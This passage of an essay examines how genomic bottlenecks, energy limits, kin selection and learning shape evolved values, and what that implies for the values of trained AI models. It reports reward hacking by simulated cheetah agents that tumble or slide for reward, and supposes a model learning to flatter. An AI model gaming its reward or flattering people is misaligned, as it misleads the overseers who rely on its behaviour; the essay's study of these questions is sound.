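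The generated connections were also more regular. The correlation between the connections of different modules was 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. In networks with small modules, the generated connections withstood random disturbances better. This advantage is hard to interpret because the two kinds of network had weights of different scales, but the researchers applied disturbances of the same absolute size to both. The regularity is within each network, so it doesn't show that repeated runs produce similar networks. The generated networks depended more on their random starting weights than the directly trained ones did, and some took much longer than others to begin making progress.

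### The cheetah that stopped tumbling

The experiment most relevant to values rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward quickly and penalized it for using force. After several thousand attempts, uncompressed networks sometimes learned to make the cheetah run normally, but more often they made it tumble on its head or flip over and slide on its back. These methods often earned about as much reward as running. Shuvaev and colleagues call them reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Networks generated through a 4.9-fold bottleneck made the cheetah run normally from the first attempt and never learned to make it tumble or flip.

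The researchers then increased gravity by 50 per cent. The compressed network did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed one, transferred with all its weights, learned much more slowly because it first had to unlearn its odd way of moving.

Sliding and running both produced the forward speed that the cheetah was rewarded for, so compression did not make its behavior match the reward more closely. Compression changed which of several well-rewarded solutions appeared, and the new one happened to be the one people had wanted. If sliding had been easier to encode than running, the same bottleneck would presumably have produced cheetahs that slid. The evidence is also thin, because the cheetah's network had only 6,092 adjustable numbers and the learning curves come from four runs. The compressed networks had also gone through repeated rounds of training and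 regeneration, so compression may not be the only cause of the difference.

Shuvaev and colleagues' method also differs from evolution in that gradient descent trained both networks, whereas selection works on random mutations. What the large network learned also went straight into the next generation's genome, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the net effect is similar, because selection can gradually build in a behaviour when animals that learn it quickly have an advantage. Hamidi and colleagues also used gradients throughout. None of the tasks in either study involved another creature to befriend or deceive, so any conclusion about social values has to be by analogy.

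### A genome too small for a guide to lying

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that selection sometimes builds creatures that really care about being honest because it cannot encode a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. As with friendship, a few genes solved the problem by making them really care about honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent has much less need for such a compact solution, though it too leans somewhat towards simplicity.

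The formula for J helps show what must be true for this argument to hold. We can compare three possible dispositions, using invented numbers for the opportunities each makes an animal lose (the error) and the bits of genome each requires. Selection favours the disposition with the lowest J.

| Disposition | Error | Bits | J if λ = 0.001 | J if λ = 0.01 | J if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always be honest | 5 | 10 | 5.01 | 5.1 | 7 |
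| Lie only to outsiders | 2 | 30 | 2.03 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Full guide to lying | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 200 |

Selection favours the full guide when storing information in the genome carries a small penalty, and honesty when the penalty is very large. At intermediate penalties, the bottleneck removes the guide and leaves an animal that lies to outsiders. Showing that a small genome favours honesty would require evidence that short dishonest rules work badly or that even 20 extra bits carry a large penalty. The second seems unlikely for a genome that can specify the shape of a burrow.

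Lack of storage doesn't rule out the guide either. A list of a million situations, with one bit each for whether lying pays, would fill about a 500th of the capacity of the human genome's functional part. Writing the list would be harder. Even if selection did nothing else, it would take a million generations at Yudkowsky's old estimate of one bit per generation, or about 1,700 at the upper bound of 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues calculated. The genes would also need some way to pick out each situation in a brain that had not yet learned about it. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how much selection can add to the genome than about how much the genome can hold.

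The cheetah experiment gives the argument some support, since a bottleneck removed a group of strange but effective tricks. *BeamRider* is evidence against it. A network that plays the game well has to respond differently to many situations, yet most of that skill survived heavy compression, presumably because the situations have a lot in common. Safe lies also have a lot in common. Many are safe because the victim cannot find out or cannot retaliate, and a rule based on either condition would be short.

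Other animals are a bigger problem for the argument. Zador notes that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal, so other mammals, including the lions that kill each other's cubs, face roughly the same bottleneck. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young, and the instructions for doing this also have to fit into a genome. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most evolved organisms are not like humans in this respect. If so, a small genome is at best one of several conditions. It might explain why a species that already needed to look honest came to care about honesty, but not why it needed to look honest.

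People don't fit the top row of the table especially well either. Mineault and colleagues claim that evolution has shaped the brain to impose strong constraints on human behaviour, which let people learn from and take part in society. But they also mention warfare and a preference for people closer to us by family, politics or race. Someone who is scrupulously honest with friends but deceives enemies without hesitation is closer to the middle row.

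A direct test would put agents in a setting where a reputation for honesty benefits them, pass some of them through a bottleneck, and then see which ones lie when they can't be caught. Neither Shuvaev and colleagues nor Hamidi and colleagues tried this. Until someone does, the argument is a plausible account of one influence on human honesty, but weak grounds for predicting that a mind without a bottleneck will lack honesty.

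### Having to work from birth

Animals also have to stay alive while they grow. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador compares two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One is born with 98 per cent of its adult performance, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter.

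Shuvaev and colleagues turn this into a simple formula for the chance of still being alive:

p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − γ(1 − c)]

Here c is the share of decisions the animal gets right, and γ is the chance that a wrong decision kills it. If γ is 0.1, an animal that gets 94 per cent of decisions right has a 99.4 per cent chance of surviving each step and about a 94 per cent chance of surviving ten. For an animal that gets only 10 per cent right, those chances are 91 per cent and about 39 per cent. Learning would narrow the gap only for animals that live long enough to learn.

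The advantage of inborn skill shrinks when the world changes quickly. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Species therefore differ in how much they rely on learning, and humans rely on it unusually heavily. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that the survival formula does not explain why so many young mammals are helpless for so long. Parents who feed and protect their young presumably lower γ, making mistakes less harmful.

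Even a helpless infant needs some preferences from the start, such as wanting milk and warmth. These have to come from the genome because the infant cannot wait to learn them. As the infant grows, its brain must also control a heavier body. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that their increase in gravity can represent this change. If so, the cheetah's ordinary gait was better suited to growing up than sliding was.

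The honesty argument also has a version based on childhood. A child depends on adults for years before it can judge which lies are safe, so a disposition to be honest without making that judgement would be useful early on. But a creature can function at every age with dispositions that change as it grows. A young animal, for example, can stay close to its mother for months and then leave for good. Development therefore constrains what a creature can want early in life much more than what it wants as an adult.

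### The cost of signals and wires

The human brain makes up less than 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its calories, according to Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*. The cortex uses half of that. In grey matter, where most of the brain's cell bodies and connections lie, the currents that excite neurons at their connections account for about 57 per cent of the energy used for electrical signals, and the impulses that neurons send out for another 23 per cent.

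Padamsey and colleagues studied what happens when this energy is scarce. They fed male mice so little that their weight fell to 85 per cent of normal over two to three weeks, then let them eat their fill before each recording so that the results would not reflect immediate hunger. Neurons in the visual cortex spent 29 per cent less energy on excitatory currents but fired just as often, because they had become easier to trigger.

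The saving made vision less precise. Random fluctuations set off impulses more easily, so neurons tuned to stripes at one angle responded to a 32 per cent wider range of angles. The mice could still tell very different patterns apart, but did worse than well-fed mice when two sets of stripes differed by only 7.5 degrees. Ten days of extra leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the neurons' precision. This suggests that the loss was a regulated response to low fat reserves and not simply a failure of starving cells.

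The response varies even among mice. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* found no significant change in energy use or visual precision in food-restricted females, whose leptin also did not fall significantly. An energy constraint that all brains face can therefore lead to different solutions within one species. Padamsey and colleagues cite work showing that in fruit flies, food shortage switches off the pathways needed for long-term memory, and that switching them back on restores memory but makes the flies less likely to survive.

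Researchers can add a penalty to an artificial network and see what it changes. Ali, Kietzmann, van Gerven and colleagues (2022) penalised a network for the energy it would use if it were a brain. Quanta Magazine's *To Be Energy-Efficient, Brains Predict Their Perceptions* (2021) described the experiment before its formal publication. The network received images of digits in counting order, starting at a random point, and had to learn which came next while keeping its weights as small as possible. Some of its units came to represent the expected digit, while others were most active when the prediction was wrong. Neuroscientists call this arrangement predictive coding, which earlier modellers had built in by hand. Kanaka Rajan, a neuroscientist who did not take part, suspected the two kinds of unit arose because only neurons at the edge of the network received the images, but she expected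 some form of prediction would appear anyway.

Zhang, Chitic and Bohté repeated the idea with three layers of more realistic neurons in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (2025). Each neuron had two compartments, one for signals from the layer below and one for those from the layer above. An energy penalty on the voltage difference between the compartments raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 1.83 to 2.41 per cent and reduced the number of impulses. It also allowed the network to reconstruct its internal picture of an expected digit without being shown one. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the penalty rewards agreement between incoming and expected signals. Zhang and colleagues note that the penalty can be read either as an energy cost or as a comparison of the two signals.

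Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) instead gave each unit in a network a position in a virtual space and made connections between distant units harder to build, according to the University of Cambridge. The network then learned to find the shortest route through a simple maze. It developed hubs, which are highly connected units that pass information across the network, and single units came to represent a mixture of things such as the goal and the next move. The brains of complex animals have both features. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* used the positions of real brain regions and found that only networks with this layout could predict activity in brain scans. The layout shaped the networks early in training, but its influence partly faded as they learned their task.

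These experiments support the view that energy and distance help explain why different brains arrive at similar designs. They show much less about values, because the researchers chose each network's goal. A network that predicts digits using little energy still has the goal of predicting digits. In terms of the chain rule from the first section, limits on energy and distance add to D(competence), and nobody has yet shown that they add much to the constraint on values among equally capable minds.

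Limited energy might still affect values indirectly. Working out the best action in every case takes more processing than following a general disposition, so pressure to save energy would favour relying on dispositions. That would favour honesty over carefully calculating when to lie. It would equally favour distrusting all strangers over getting to know each one, so it doesn't favour kind values in particular.

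### Which limits trained networks share

Ordinary training has no direct equivalent of the genomic bottleneck. When developers build on an existing network, they usually copy all or much of its weights, whereas an animal passes on only what fits in its genome. The nearest equivalent is the network's architecture, which people can describe in a short program. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detector across a whole image, and Zador compares this to the kind of inborn constraint that evolution would produce. Such an architecture helps a network process images but doesn't specify its goals.

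Ordinary training also leaves networks with many weights they barely need. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often remove 90 per cent of a trained network's weights with very little loss of accuracy. The experiments show that developers could add a bottleneck. Whether it would improve a model's values depends on what is simplest to encode. If flattery worked everywhere in training, a model might still learn to flatter despite the bottleneck, because that behaviour can be encoded very compactly.

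Energy and distance affect trained networks mostly through their developers. Electricity bills influence how large a model a company builds and how long the company trains it, but the loss usually has no term for energy use. *Paying the Price for Reach* (2025) points out that standard recurrent networks, the type used in many models of the brain, also ignore where units are and the resources needed to connect them. Many training methods do include a mild penalty on large weights, which resembles the penalty that Ali and colleagues imposed. Zhang and colleagues used such a weight penalty in all their networks, but only those with an additional energy penalty showed predictive coding, so the weight penalty may be too weak or too different to have the same effect.

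Since a half-trained network doesn't have to survive, it also doesn't need early preferences that keep it alive until it can learn better ones.

Language models have their own limit on how many steps they can compute in sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers with about four operations in each that must happen one after another. This allows only about 500 successive steps before each token, though each step includes an enormous number of parallel calculations. For longer chains of thought, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back, as newer reasoning models do at length. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" is that models of that period made up for their lack of depth by memorising a vast number of fairly shallow patterns. They add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

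If the guess is right, trained networks, like brains, have to limit how much they compute, but they can do so differently. A brain that lacks the resources to work everything out has to fall back on the general dispositions its genes and learning have given it. A language model can also fall back on a large store of patterns for particular situations. Behaviour that looks like a single value in a model could therefore come from many separate patterns, which might produce conflicting behaviour in a situation that training never covered.

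## Which values selection on reproduction favours

A brain that cannot work everything out has to rely on general dispositions. Animals want food, warmth, sex, status and company, and most of them presumably have no idea that these things lead to descendants. Although selection favours animals that leave more offspring, it has given them these wants rather than a wish for as many descendants as possible. Economists and biologists have explained why in terms that would apply to evolved creatures anywhere. Similar reasoning shows when selection favours concern for others, but it explains much less about kindness to outsiders.

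### Wanting food instead of descendants

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by caring only about offspring. Real animals benefit from wanting other things too, because they misjudge what their actions will lead to.

Their model has a single decision. An animal can eat some food, perhaps at some risk, or leave it. It then survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. The animal sees only imperfect signs of p and q, which it turns into an estimate δ of the difference p − q. Success gives it a utility of 1, and eating gives it an extra utility y whatever happens afterwards. It eats if

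y + δ > 0

Selection favours the y that leads to success most often, which satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

The left side is the true average advantage of eating when the animal is undecided. If it is above zero, undecided animals ought to eat, and a slightly stronger liking for food makes them do so. Selection therefore raises y until the average reaches zero. Liking food for its own sake is useless only if the animal already judges these borderline cases correctly.

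In one example, the animal sees p exactly, and p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's signs of it are pure noise. With no liking for food, the animal succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best liking, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5 per cent. This makes up for part of the animal's ignorance, since an animal that knew q would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time.

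Selection can adjust a taste much more easily than it can supply knowledge of nutrition. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, the ones with the best diets leave more young, and no brain has to represent vitamin A. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a couple of dozen pages could describe basic grammar, whereas even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. An individual can't learn much of this from experience either, because it would have to compare the effects of different diets on many births. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes the result as a division of labour in which a long evolutionary history has established that food is good and the individual knows where the food is today.

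The strength of a want is therefore a poor guide to how much its object contributes to reproduction. Courtship matters a great deal, but an animal that likes sex and knows how to get it needs no separate liking for courtship. Fears can also be out of proportion to the danger. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where a snake kills one visitor in 1,000 and the others notice nothing, and a mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. Although the mushroom is deadlier, someone who wrongly thinks it safe will almost certainly fall ill the first time and stop eating it. A person who makes the same mistake about the swamp will keep crossing it, and has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 trips. Selection should therefore favour an innate fear of snakes more strongly than one of mushrooms, and make that fear resistant to reassurance.

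Seeing an option can also affect how people feel about not choosing it. People find cashews on the table hard to resist but happily leave them in the pantry, and seeing them without eating them can feel worse than not seeing them at all. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this effect can also be useful. An ancestor who decided against a dangerous hunt probably had good reasons, whereas one who turned down meat already in front of him was more likely to be underestimating the next famine. Feeling worse about leaving visible food uneaten corrects that mistake without encouraging reckless hunting.

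By this reasoning, any evolved creature with limited knowledge will value proxies for reproduction, so its values will not track reproduction perfectly. We can't predict which proxies from this reasoning alone, because they depend on what the creature's ancestors could perceive, what they could learn in time, and what killed them without warning.

### Stand-ins for selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors because they do the work of natural selection in advance. Heylighen gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Without a sense of taste, animals that swallowed such berries would have died of poisoning, but taste lets an animal reject the berry and survive. Later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush.

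Selectors make mistakes, as when a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous, but Heylighen thinks natural selection removes animals whose selectors are systematically wrong. That takes time, and the taste for sweet food has persisted after the scarcity that made it useful ended.

Heylighen also denies that the selectors add up to a single score. Hunger, fear and attachment each respond to part of the situation and can favour conflicting actions. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) simplify by giving their imaginary fruit gatherer one scale of happiness. The fruit stands for all the tangible goals that helped our ancestors reproduce. Rayo and Becker suggest that these included wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin.

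They assume that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and that the gatherer cannot tell two options apart if the expected happiness from each is nearly the same. A scale covering every possible harvest would make most ordinary choices feel alike. The best scale concentrates the whole difference between misery and joy at one point, the harvest to expect from a good decision. That point has to move as conditions change. In one version of the model, it is

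reference point = own last harvest + (others' harvest now − others' last harvest)

Suppose everyone gathered 10 baskets last week. If you and everyone else gather 12 this week, your reference point is 12 and you feel no better than satisfied. If you gather 10 while the others gather 12, your reference point is still 12 and you feel bad. If you gather 10 and they gather 12 again next week, your reference point is back to 10 and you have got used to being behind.

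Others' harvests matter here only because they show how much of your own result was due to the weather. So the model produces something like a desire for status even if outdoing the neighbours does not itself help you reproduce. Heylighen gives the more familiar explanation, that high-ranking animals in a group get first access to scarce food. The two explanations are compatible and could both apply to many social species. Under either one, lasting plenty would not satisfy the desire for status.

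### Relatives, partners and reputations

None of this yet gives an animal a reason to care what happens to anyone else. The best-understood reason is kinship, which the biologist William Hamilton analysed in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b the number the relative gains, and r their relatedness, which measures how much likelier the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. For full siblings r is 1/2, for half-siblings 1/4 and for first cousins 1/8. Giving up one offspring therefore pays if it gives a full sibling more than two extra, a half-sibling more than four or a cousin more than eight.

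Unrelated animals can gain from helping each other if they meet repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single meeting, defecting always scores higher. Now suppose that the players meet again with probability *w* after every round, and that each player's partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout gives an average of 3 per round. Defecting throughout gives 5 in the first round and 1 afterwards, which averages 5(1 − *w*) + *w* = 5 − 4*w* when each round is weighted by its chance of being played. Cooperating therefore does at least as well as defecting once *w* reaches 1/2.

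Animals that can choose their partners have another reason to cooperate. If cooperators can recognise each other, they pair up and earn 3, while known defectors are left with one another and earn 1. *Using the VIA Classification to Advance a Psychological Science of Virtue*, a psychology paper on character strengths, suggests that a moral reputation can bring acceptance, esteem, resources and mates, and that moral rules may have evolved to make group living possible by rewarding returned favours and punishing free riders.

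These routes favour different values. Kin selection can produce concern for others without any expectation of return, but this concern weakens quickly as relatedness falls. Reciprocity can extend to strangers, but not to those who have nothing to offer or won't be seen again. Partner choice rewards whatever others can detect, which might be real kindness or a good imitation of it. None of them directly favours caring about a powerless stranger from another group, let alone a member of another species.

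### A theorem about hidden preferences

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, ask a more general question. They place almost no restrictions on what preferences a creature might have and ask which ones selection would keep. In their model, individuals meet in pairs, each sees only its own preferences, and each acts on those preferences, but only the resulting offspring count. Let π(x, y) be the payoff in offspring to someone who does x when the other does y. The preferences that stand out are

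u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first term is the creature's own payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if the other did the same. Alger and Weibull compare the second term to Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. They call κ the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the creature is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 it always does what would be best if everyone did it.

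Selection favours the κ that equals the degree of assortment, which is the chance that a carrier of a rare type meets another carrier, minus the chance that a non-carrier meets a carrier. The degree of assortment is 0 under random matching. It is 1/2 for full siblings, because a rare type in one child came from a parent who had an even chance of passing it to the other. Upbringing can also create assortment. If each business school teaches its own values and 30 per cent of graduates go into partnership with a former schoolmate, the degree of assortment is 0.3.

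To prove this, suppose that a rare mutant does x while everyone else does y, and that the degree of assortment is κ. The mutant meets its own type with probability κ, earning π(x, x), and an ordinary member with probability 1 − κ, earning π(x, y). Its average payoff therefore equals u, as defined above. If the residents already maximise u, a mutant that behaves differently earns less than they do. If they don't, some other behaviour earns more, and a mutant that adopts it can spread.

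In the simplest case, each unit of help lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the other's by *b*. An extra unit then changes the selfish term by −(1 − κ)*c* and the moral term by κ(*b* − *c*), which add up to κ*b* − *c*. The creature helps if κ*b* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule when κ = *r*.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator gives a utility of 3, and defecting gives 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ. If the only choices are to cooperate or defect outright, the creature cooperates with a cooperator once κ reaches 1/2. The chance of meeting again has the same threshold, because in both cases a defector faces defection in a share of its encounters.

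Alger and Weibull also let creatures cooperate some of the time. At κ = 1/2, outright cooperation and outright defection against a cooperator both give 3, but cooperating half the time gives 3.125, so a population of full cooperators is not stable. The stable chance of cooperating is

x = (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ)

for κ between 1/4 and 2/3. Below that range nobody cooperates, and above it everyone always does.

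| Who meets | Degree of assortment | Stable chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Random strangers | 0 | 0% |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | 0% |
| Siblings, if a fifth of couples have their second child with new partners | 0.45 | 55% |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | 67% |
| Any pair with high enough assortment | 0.67 or more | 100% |

Full siblings score about 2.56 each on average in the stable population, although they would score 3 if they always cooperated. Selection keeps the behaviour that rare mutants cannot beat, which may leave everyone worse off than they could be.

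### How far the theorem narrows values

The theorem doesn't assume anything about primates, brains or genes, so it could apply to any species whose members inherit or copy their preferences. Purely selfish creatures generally lose out when there is any assortment and each one's payoff depends on what the other does, provided that their selfishness makes them act differently from creatures with the favoured κ. Since relatives often live near each other, some willingness to forgo selfish gains should be common among social species, not just humans.

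Its assumptions are strong, however. The population is very large, creatures meet only in pairs and don't choose their partners, and both sides of each pair face the same choices and payoffs. Each creature knows how common the different preferences are and responds as well as it can to what the others do. The proof of stability also requires the favoured type to have a single best response to the behaviour of its own population. Alger and Weibull leave open what happens in larger groups, between unequal parties such as parents and children, and in populations that permanently contain several types.

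The result can change if preferences are visible. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes creatures that fish in a shared lake, where each one's effort reduces the other's catch. Two creatures that care only about their own catch each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful mutant, which subtracts half the other's catch from its own when judging an outcome, puts in about 4.52. Its partner sees that it is spiteful and reduces its own effort to 3.87. The mutant then earns 16.02 and its partner 14.98, so spite spreads while it is rare, even with random matching. In other situations visible fairness can be an advantage, because people make better offers to someone they know will reject an unfair one. Real animals can partly read each other's preferences, so they fall between the cases of hidden and visible preferences.

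Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem constrains behaviour more than motives. A mutant that acts the same way for a different reason does just as well, so selection doesn't favour either motive. In the prisoner's dilemma, altruists who give the other's payoff half the weight of their own settle on the same 67 per cent as creatures with κ = 1/2. The two would act differently in some other situations, but selection could favour one over the other only in those situations. The same problem arises when developers judge a trained model by its behaviour.

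A high κ is also not the same as kindness. Alger and Weibull describe a country where everyone always takes the first of two actions. In one example, two people who both take the first action earn 0.5 each. If they differ, the one who took the first earns 2 and the other earns 1, and if both take the second, they earn nothing. A selfish visitor takes the second action because 1 is more than 0.5, and so gives each local 2. A visitor with κ = 1 chooses what would be best if everyone did it, which means taking the first action 60 per cent of the time. This gives the locals only 1.1 on average, so they would prefer the selfish visitor. A full altruist, who cares as much about the locals' payoff as about its own, would act like the selfish visitor.

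Alger and Weibull also expect a separate κ for each kind of encounter, so the same individual could be principled with its family and selfish in an anonymous market. They note that their theory fits people's tendency to give money away and contribute to public goods in laboratory experiments, but they leave open how much better it predicts behaviour than other theories do. Such experiments usually match strangers at random, where the theory predicts selfishness, so it can explain the generosity only with the added assumption that people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory.

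So for a given kind of encounter and a given κ, the theorem allows little variation in behaviour. Behaviour could still vary widely across species, because κ can be anything from 0 to 1 and depends on how a species mates, migrates and raises its young. The theorem gives no reason to expect evolved creatures to care about outsiders. A species that has never met us has had no assortment with us, and nothing in its past would have selected for treating us well.

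### Was kindness an accident?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people came to care about outsiders through a series of accidents. The first concerned how our ancestors predicted each other. Brains are hard to predict, but an ancestor could use its own as a model by imagining itself in someone else's position. The imagined feelings were not kept fully separate from the ancestor's own, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. They offer this as a decent guess and expect the true story to be more complicated.

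The second accident was timing. As with honesty, our ancestors needed these bonds before they were clever enough to calculate their value, so they evolved feelings instead, and friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens that became good at mathematics before they began living in large groups might feel exactly how much ancestry they share with each individual, such as 50 per cent or 12.5 per cent, and ally with everyone else only on explicit terms. They would follow Hamilton's rule more faithfully than we do, and would feel no kindness towards strangers.

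Moral argument then widened people's concern further. Yudkowsky and Soares think slavery, for example, ended partly because Christians believed that all people were equal before God. A species with different brains would have responded differently to the same arguments, and its history would have diverged from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves. The figure illustrates their uncertainty and doesn't come from a calculation.

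Some of the three steps are more accidental than others. Any species whose members have similar brains and need to predict each other could use the same shortcut, so some form of empathy might be fairly common. Empathy doesn't guarantee kindness, though, since knowing what hurts a rival also helps in hurting it. The argument from timing is stronger. General goodwill sometimes benefits those who give nothing back, and selection would tend to make it more selective, given enough time and the necessary variation. Humans may have become powerful before that happened. How often other species would do so depends on how fast their intelligence grew compared with how fast selection could narrow their sympathies, and nobody knows how fast either usually happens.

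Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is compatible with Alger and Weibull's theorem. The theorem gives reason to expect restraint towards relatives and others who tend to share one's type, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such restraint usually grows into concern for everyone.

Evidence about people can't settle how often evolution produces kindness. Even if anthropologists found that every society praises helping kin, returning favours and sharing fairly, those societies would not be independent trials of what evolution produces, because they share nearly all their genes and a long common past. We also ask about kindness because we have it and value it, just as the ant-like aliens from the first section might ask how often evolution produces perfect loyalty to a queen. Our own kindness is therefore weaker evidence than kindness discovered in a species picked at random. Human evidence can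 still test a theory such as Hamilton's, which we can then use to make predictions about any species that meets its conditions, but there is no comparable theory of universal kindness to test.

Yudkowsky and Soares still think aliens are more likely than an AI to have such kindness, partly because aliens live among their own kind, where some concern for others can be useful, and can use their own brains to understand their neighbours. An AI has no toes or pain nerves, so it can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn about creatures unlike itself from scratch. This explains why an AI would not come to care by the same route as our ancestors, but it doesn't rule out other routes, such as learning from human text.

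## What evolution leaves to learning and culture

People also have to learn much of what they care about. A newborn wants milk, warmth and comfort. Twenty years later the same person may care about a football club, a religion and a few close friends, none of which the genome could have encoded. Selection changes how brains learn and what they find rewarding over generations, and experience then sets the strength of most of the brain's connections within each life.

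### Two loops

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes selection and learning as two optimisation loops that affect each other. Evolution gives a nervous system a starting state from which it learns well, and what the animal learns affects its fitness. Learning is much faster. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Selection shifts the balance of inherited traits once in that time.

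Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, matches the loops to parts of the brain. His "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and builds up everything a person knows. His "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies. These circuits supply the innate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, and Byrnes counts dozens of them in *Social drives 1*. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a LessWrong post, guesses that a few thousand lines of code could describe the innate reward circuits, but that describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

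Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, built both loops in a computer. Their agents had to find goals in random mazes that they had never seen. The connections that could learn started each life at random and then changed by the rule

Δw = m(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

where x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, m is a signal modelled on the brain chemical dopamine that turns learning up or down, and A to D are inherited settings. An evolutionary procedure adjusted the settings according to how well the agents had done by the end of their lives.

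Giving every connection its own four settings would make the "genome" larger than the network, so Wang and colleagues attached the settings to neurons. For two layers of 100 neurons each, this takes 800 numbers instead of 40,000. In the hardest mazes, agents with about 1,300 inherited numbers, none of which described a maze, did better than a standard network that had memory and more than 20,000 inherited numbers. A small genome can therefore produce a capable animal by specifying how it learns, although the researchers chose the goal in this experiment.

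### Can genes point at a learned idea?

It is harder to see how genes could make someone care about something the brain must first learn about. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares this to the problem facing an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will form some concept of a tree during training, but the engineer can't know in advance which weights will hold it, so can't write code that finds the concept and rewards it.

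Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. The concept of family forms somewhere in a cortex that probably started out random, and its location and coding differ from person to person. He infers that no inherited circuit fires when someone thinks about their family, death, cheating on a partner or a person of higher status. The concept of fairness would presumably be just as hard for genes to target. However, genes can specify responses to things that arrive through the senses by a fixed route. The nerve cells of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces, and that detector to a reward.

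Turner doubts that a circuit could find the concept of a person by looking where it usually forms, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit that checked the usual location would miss their concept of a person, so they ought to lose whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces. He puts the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 3 per cent.

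That seems too low if indirect access counts. As a critic of Turner's essay pointed out, just imagining a stranger with a weapon can set off the body's old fear responses, so inherited circuits do respond to some learned ideas. Turner wanted evidence that they can respond to abstract concepts too. Genes might also specify a concept by example. If they encoded a few crude pictures of trees, the grown brain could search for the neurons that responded most strongly to them, and the genes wouldn't need to encode where those neurons are.

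### From smiling faces to friends

Byrnes's theory works much like this search by example. His first example is the fear of spiders. A circuit in the brainstem reacts to small skittering shapes, though it makes many mistakes. Elsewhere in the brain, a predictor receives whatever the cortex is currently representing and learns to predict that reaction. After enough encounters with spiders, the predictor responds to the idea of a spider, so a person gets nervous when told one is behind them.

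The predictor could easily associate fear with the wrong concept. Someone daydreaming about a holiday when the spider appeared might come to fear holidays. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider before the predictor learns. The genome can then attach fear to a concept without specifying where in the brain that concept is.

The same parts could turn a reward for smiling faces into concern for friends. Suppose that a smile gives a small child a reward of 1, and that each time the child sees a certain playmate, Anna, smile, the predictor moves a fifth of the way towards that reward:

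p ← p + 0.2(1 − p)

The prediction attached to Anna starts at 0 and rises to 0.2 after one smile, 0.36 after two, and 0.89 after ten. By then her voice or name alone makes the child feel good. So far the child likes Anna only as it might like a toy that plays a tune.

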